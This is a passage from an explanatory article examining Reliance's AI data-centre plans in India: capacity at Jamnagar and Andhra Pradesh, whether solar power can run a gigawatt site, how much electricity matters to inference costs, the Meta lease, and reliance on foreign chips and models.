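On 29 August 2025, exactly a year after the speech, Ambani announced Reliance Intelligence, the group's AI subsidiary. Reliance Industries' *Press Releases* lists new partnerships that day with Google Cloud, Google's computing rental business, and with Meta. Outlook Money's *Reliance Industries share price jumps over 3% after Q2 results* reports that Anshuman Thakur, head of strategy at Jio Platforms, said Reliance Intelligence would invest in the infrastructure and sell its services through Jio. The article also describes the Jamnagar site as a joint project with Google Cloud.

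In November 2025 Reliance agreed to build a second site, of one gigawatt, in the south-eastern state of Andhra Pradesh. The site was not in the 2024 plan.

In his February 2026 keynote, Ambani pledged ₹10 lakh crore (₹10 trillion, or about $105 billion) over seven years for his AI plans, and said the first 120 megawatts at Jamnagar would start up in the second half of 2026. Spread evenly, the pledge comes to ₹1.43 trillion a year. Reliance Industries reported group-wide capital spending of ₹1.44 trillion in the year to March 2026, so it would have to roughly double its investment to meet the pledge entirely with extra money. Otherwise it would have to cut other spending, or count solar farms and network equipment it already planned to buy. It isn't clear which of these Ambani had in mind.

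On 10 June 2026 Reliance announced that it would build a 168-megawatt data centre at Jamnagar for Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp. Nine days later Akash Ambani told shareholders that Reliance would commission the first 120 megawatts by the end of the year.

| Site | Capacity | Share of 1 GW | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamnagar, first phase | 120 MW | 12% | under construction, due by the end of 2026 |
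| Jamnagar, for Meta | 168 MW | 17% | agreed, due by June 2028 |
| Jamnagar, later phases | not stated | unknown | planned |
| Andhra Pradesh | 1,000 MW | 100% | planned |

By early December, no public report had clearly confirmed that any of the 120 megawatts was running. If Meta's building is separate from the first phase, as the different dates suggest, Jamnagar has 288 megawatts of capacity with a delivery date. Reliance doesn't seem to have said how many of the smaller inference sites it has opened.

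Akash Ambani also said that Reliance was putting into service a first batch of GB300s, a recent Nvidia AI chip. He said the batch was equivalent for inference to more than 75,000 H100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, and that the full 120 megawatts could provide the equivalent of over 200,000. In proportion, the first batch would use about 45 megawatts, or 4.5% of a gigawatt.

He didn't give the number of GB300s. It must be well below 75,000, because each does the work of several H100s. The exact ratio depends on the AI model and on how Reliance measures speed, so the 75,000 figure is only a rough guide to how many people the chips could serve. It is also unclear where the chips were in June, when the first phase at Jamnagar was still months from completion.

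*India Data Centre Market Update*, by the property consultancy Knight Frank, names Jamnagar as a new growth area but warns that projects need reliable power, transmission lines, permits and water before they can operate. Reliance has a plausible answer on water, since it intends to cool Meta's building with desalinated seawater, but power is a harder problem.

### Could solar panels run a gigawatt data centre?

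A data centre that draws one gigawatt around the clock uses 8.76 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Counting nights and clouds, solar panels in a sunny part of India produce perhaps 20 to 25% of their rated capacity on average. A gigawatt of panels therefore yields 1.75 to 2.19 terawatt-hours a year, so the data centre would need four to five gigawatts of panels.

Reliance would also need storage. If the panels can carry the whole load for ten hours on a clear day, batteries have to supply one gigawatt for the other 14 hours, which takes 14 gigawatt-hours plus a margin for losses. The monsoon is a bigger problem, because batteries that can cover one night can't make up for a week of thick cloud. To keep running through the cloud, Reliance would need many more panels, another source such as wind, or the public grid.

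Most companies that advertise renewable power also use the grid. They may sell surplus solar electricity at midday, buy electricity at night, and count themselves as fully renewable if the two amounts match over the year. India gets most of its electricity from coal, so a data centre on this arrangement would run partly on coal after dark. Ambani's "powered entirely" could mean renewable power in every hour or only as an annual total. Renewable power in every hour would be much more impressive, and more expensive.

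Reliance Industries' *Making Significant Strides towards a Net Carbon Zero Future*, a chapter of its report for the year to March 2026, includes plans for a six-gigawatt solar project in Andhra Pradesh. At the same 20 to 25% of capacity, the project would generate an average of 1.2 to 1.5 gigawatts. Over a year, that would be enough to power the data centre planned there and cover some storage losses.

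Akash Ambani said the Jamnagar data centres would get their electricity from Reliance's solar farms in Kutch, a dry district across the gulf from the city. Reliance has 550,000 acres there, about three times the area of Singapore, and says it could install up to 55 megawatts of panels a day. At that rate, installing enough panels for a gigawatt data centre would take about three months.

Actual production is far behind. Reliance Industries' *RIL Analyst Meeting 2Q FY26* (2025) reported four working assembly lines for solar modules (the finished panels) and said the first line for the cells inside them would start that October. By March 2026 Reliance had made its first 200 megawatts of modules, which would generate an average of 40 to 50 megawatts. The first phase at Jamnagar needs 120 megawatts at full load. Reliance can buy panels from other manufacturers, so its own factory needn't delay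 the data centre.

Chaliawala (2025) reported that the Kutch plants would begin generating between April and September 2026. Reliance doesn't appear to have published the plants' output since. The company's battery factory was due to open in stages from 2026, with an initial capacity of 40 gigawatt-hours of batteries a year. The batteries needed to run a one-gigawatt data centre overnight would take about a third of a year's production at that capacity.

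The data centres will also compete with Reliance's other plans for the same electricity. The company wants the capacity to make the equivalent of three million tonnes of green hydrogen a year by 2032, using renewable power to split water. At about 50 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, that would take 150 terawatt-hours a year, or 17 times as much as a gigawatt data centre would use. If Reliance builds close to that much renewable generation, it will easily find power for AI. If the solar programme falls well short, the company will have to choose which customers get the green electricity.

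### Was Reliance "the only company" with this power?

Ambani told shareholders in 2024 that Reliance was uniquely placed to lead because it was "the only company with access to such green power". Taken literally, this was wrong. Reliance's Kutch farms were about two years from their planned start, and the Adani group, which also has interests in data centres, was already operating more than ten gigawatts of renewable capacity.

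Data-centre owners can also buy green power instead of producing it. Meta is working with two other Indian suppliers, CleanMax and Fourth Partner Energy, to support nearly a gigawatt of renewable energy, according to The Pioneer's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026).

Ambani may have meant that no other company combined so many steps. Reliance plans to make the cells, panels and batteries, run the solar farms, and use the electricity in its own data centres. That would be unusual and could save money by cutting out other firms' profit margins, but in 2024 it was still a plan. Reliance's annual report describes the factory complex more carefully, as one it envisages becoming the world's largest "outside China", where most solar panels come from.

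### How much does electricity matter to the cost of AI?

Even free electricity would probably cut the cost of inference by only about a tenth. The example below uses assumed round numbers to show the proportions for one advanced AI chip. Reliance's real costs will differ.

| Cost | Assumption | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chip, with its share of the server and cabling | $50,000, lasting 5 years | $10,000 |
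| Building, power supply and cooling equipment | $20,000, lasting 20 years | $1,000 |
| Electricity | 2 kilowatts all year, including cooling, at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour | $1,050 |
| Staff, repairs and network | | $1,000 |
| Total | | $13,050 |

Electricity makes up 8% of the total cost. If its price doubled, its share would rise to 15%. The example leaves out interest on the money Reliance would need for chips and buildings. Including that interest would make electricity's share smaller.

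The chip is the largest cost, and Reliance has little control over its price. Nvidia sells to every large cloud company, and the biggest buyers can probably bargain at least as hard as Reliance. Google also designs its own AI chips, which lets it avoid Nvidia's profit margin. Cheaper Indian labour and construction would reduce only Reliance's smaller costs.

Utilisation, the share of time that chips spend doing useful work, matters more than electricity. The chip in the example costs almost the same whether it is busy or idle. Raising its utilisation from 40% to 50% would reduce the cost of each answer by nearly 20%, more than twice the saving from free electricity. Jio's many customers could give Reliance an advantage if enough of them use its AI services. But India has a single time zone, so chips that serve only Indians would have spare capacity at night. Reliance could fill some of it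 with foreign customers or with jobs that can wait, such as training models, or it could leave the chips idle and save on batteries.

The cost of running AI also depends on the model's efficiency. A smaller model may answer a farmer's question well enough with a tenth of the computing, which would save far more than the cheapest solar farm could. But any company can choose a smaller model, so this alone won't give India the lowest cost in the world.

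Green power could still help Reliance in ways the example doesn't cover. Data-centre developers in many countries have struggled to get enough electricity, and a company with its own supply may be able to open data centres sooner. *Meta strikes its first India data-centre deal with Reliance* (Constantin, 2026) describes the agreement as part of a wider search by large cloud companies for cheaper power and land.

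Reliance doesn't appear to have published a price for inference at Jamnagar, so outsiders can't compare it with rivals' prices. A fair comparison would use the price per million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) for the same model at the same speed. Even then, a low price might reflect a subsidy, as the free Google AI Pro offer did, rather than low computing costs.

In June 2026 Akash Ambani promised to make AI "dramatically more affordable" for every Indian by the end of the decade. His father's 2024 speech had set no deadline, but it had included the goal of the lowest cost in the world, which Akash didn't repeat. He also said the biggest hurdle for AI in India was the scarcity and high cost of computing, which Reliance had set out to remove nearly two years earlier.

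### Does Meta's data centre serve India?

Ambani announced the Jamnagar sites in 2024 as "a truly national AI infrastructure". Reliance Industries' *Reliance and Meta to Develop AI-Enabled Data Centre in Jamnagar, Gujarat* (2026) says that the building for Meta will instead serve Meta's "global infrastructure", including its main business and AI computing. Reliance will design, build and run the site, and Meta will lease capacity there. Indian Chemical News' *Reliance and Meta partner to build India's first AI-enabled data centre* (2026) adds that Meta will lease all 168 megawatts and cover all the operating costs. If so, Meta will have 58% of the Jamnagar capacity that has a delivery date.

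Reliance argues that the project helps make India a global centre for AI infrastructure and fits the government's policy of attracting foreign investment in data centres. It also points to Jamnagar's advantages, such as nearby landing stations for undersea internet cables and Jio's fibre network. The financial argument is also reasonable, because rent from a rich, reliable tenant could help pay for power lines, desalination and a skilled workforce that Reliance's other data centres could share. Reliance would also learn how to build at this scale without first having to find thousands of customers.

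The main objection is that an Indian start-up or hospital can't run its software on computers that Meta has leased for itself. The lease doesn't directly lower the price of inference for anyone else, and it uses land, engineers and renewable power that Reliance could have used to provide computing to Indian users. At full load, Meta's building would need 670 to 840 megawatts of solar panels, several times what Reliance had made by March 2026.

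Indians will benefit somewhat from the building, since hundreds of millions of them use WhatsApp and Meta may answer some of their AI requests from Jamnagar. But they could already use Meta's services from data centres abroad. The building looks much more like an export business than a part of "AI Everywhere For Everyone". It would support the national plan if Reliance used the profits and experience to build cheaper computing for Indian customers. Because Meta has an option to expand, it also matters how much room and power Reliance keeps for those customers.

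### Dependence on foreign firms

Reliance presents its AI plans as a step toward Indian self-sufficiency. Ambani says in Reliance Industries' *Chairman and Managing Director's Statement* that he wants "sovereign AI capabilities" that are designed in India and open to every Indian. In June 2026 he told shareholders that India "should not be a mere consumer of AI created elsewhere". But the chips he has announced come from Nvidia, and the best-known models in his plans come from Google and Meta.

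Hosting the computers in India, as Ambani promised in 2024, gives Indian authorities more power over them, but foreign governments keep some influence. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips India could buy. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before it took effect, but a later administration could introduce a similar rule. With a warrant, American authorities can also make American companies hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. This could apply to customers' data at Jamnagar if Google Cloud controls it.

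Akash Ambani argued that no company can build the future alone, and that Reliance should combine the best foreign technology with Indian infrastructure, expertise and rules. He also promised businesses "portability", meaning they could move their AI work elsewhere. Relying on foreign technology is sensible for a company that wants to offer good AI soon, since designing a competitive chip or model from scratch would take years and might fail.

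Reliance is more exposed to some suppliers than to others. Meta lets others download its Llama models, so a copy on Reliance's servers would keep working if the partnership ended. Google could withdraw Gemini, which would force Reliance to switch its customers to another model. Nvidia chips already in Jamnagar would keep running, but Reliance would struggle to get from 120 megawatts to a gigawatt without buying more.
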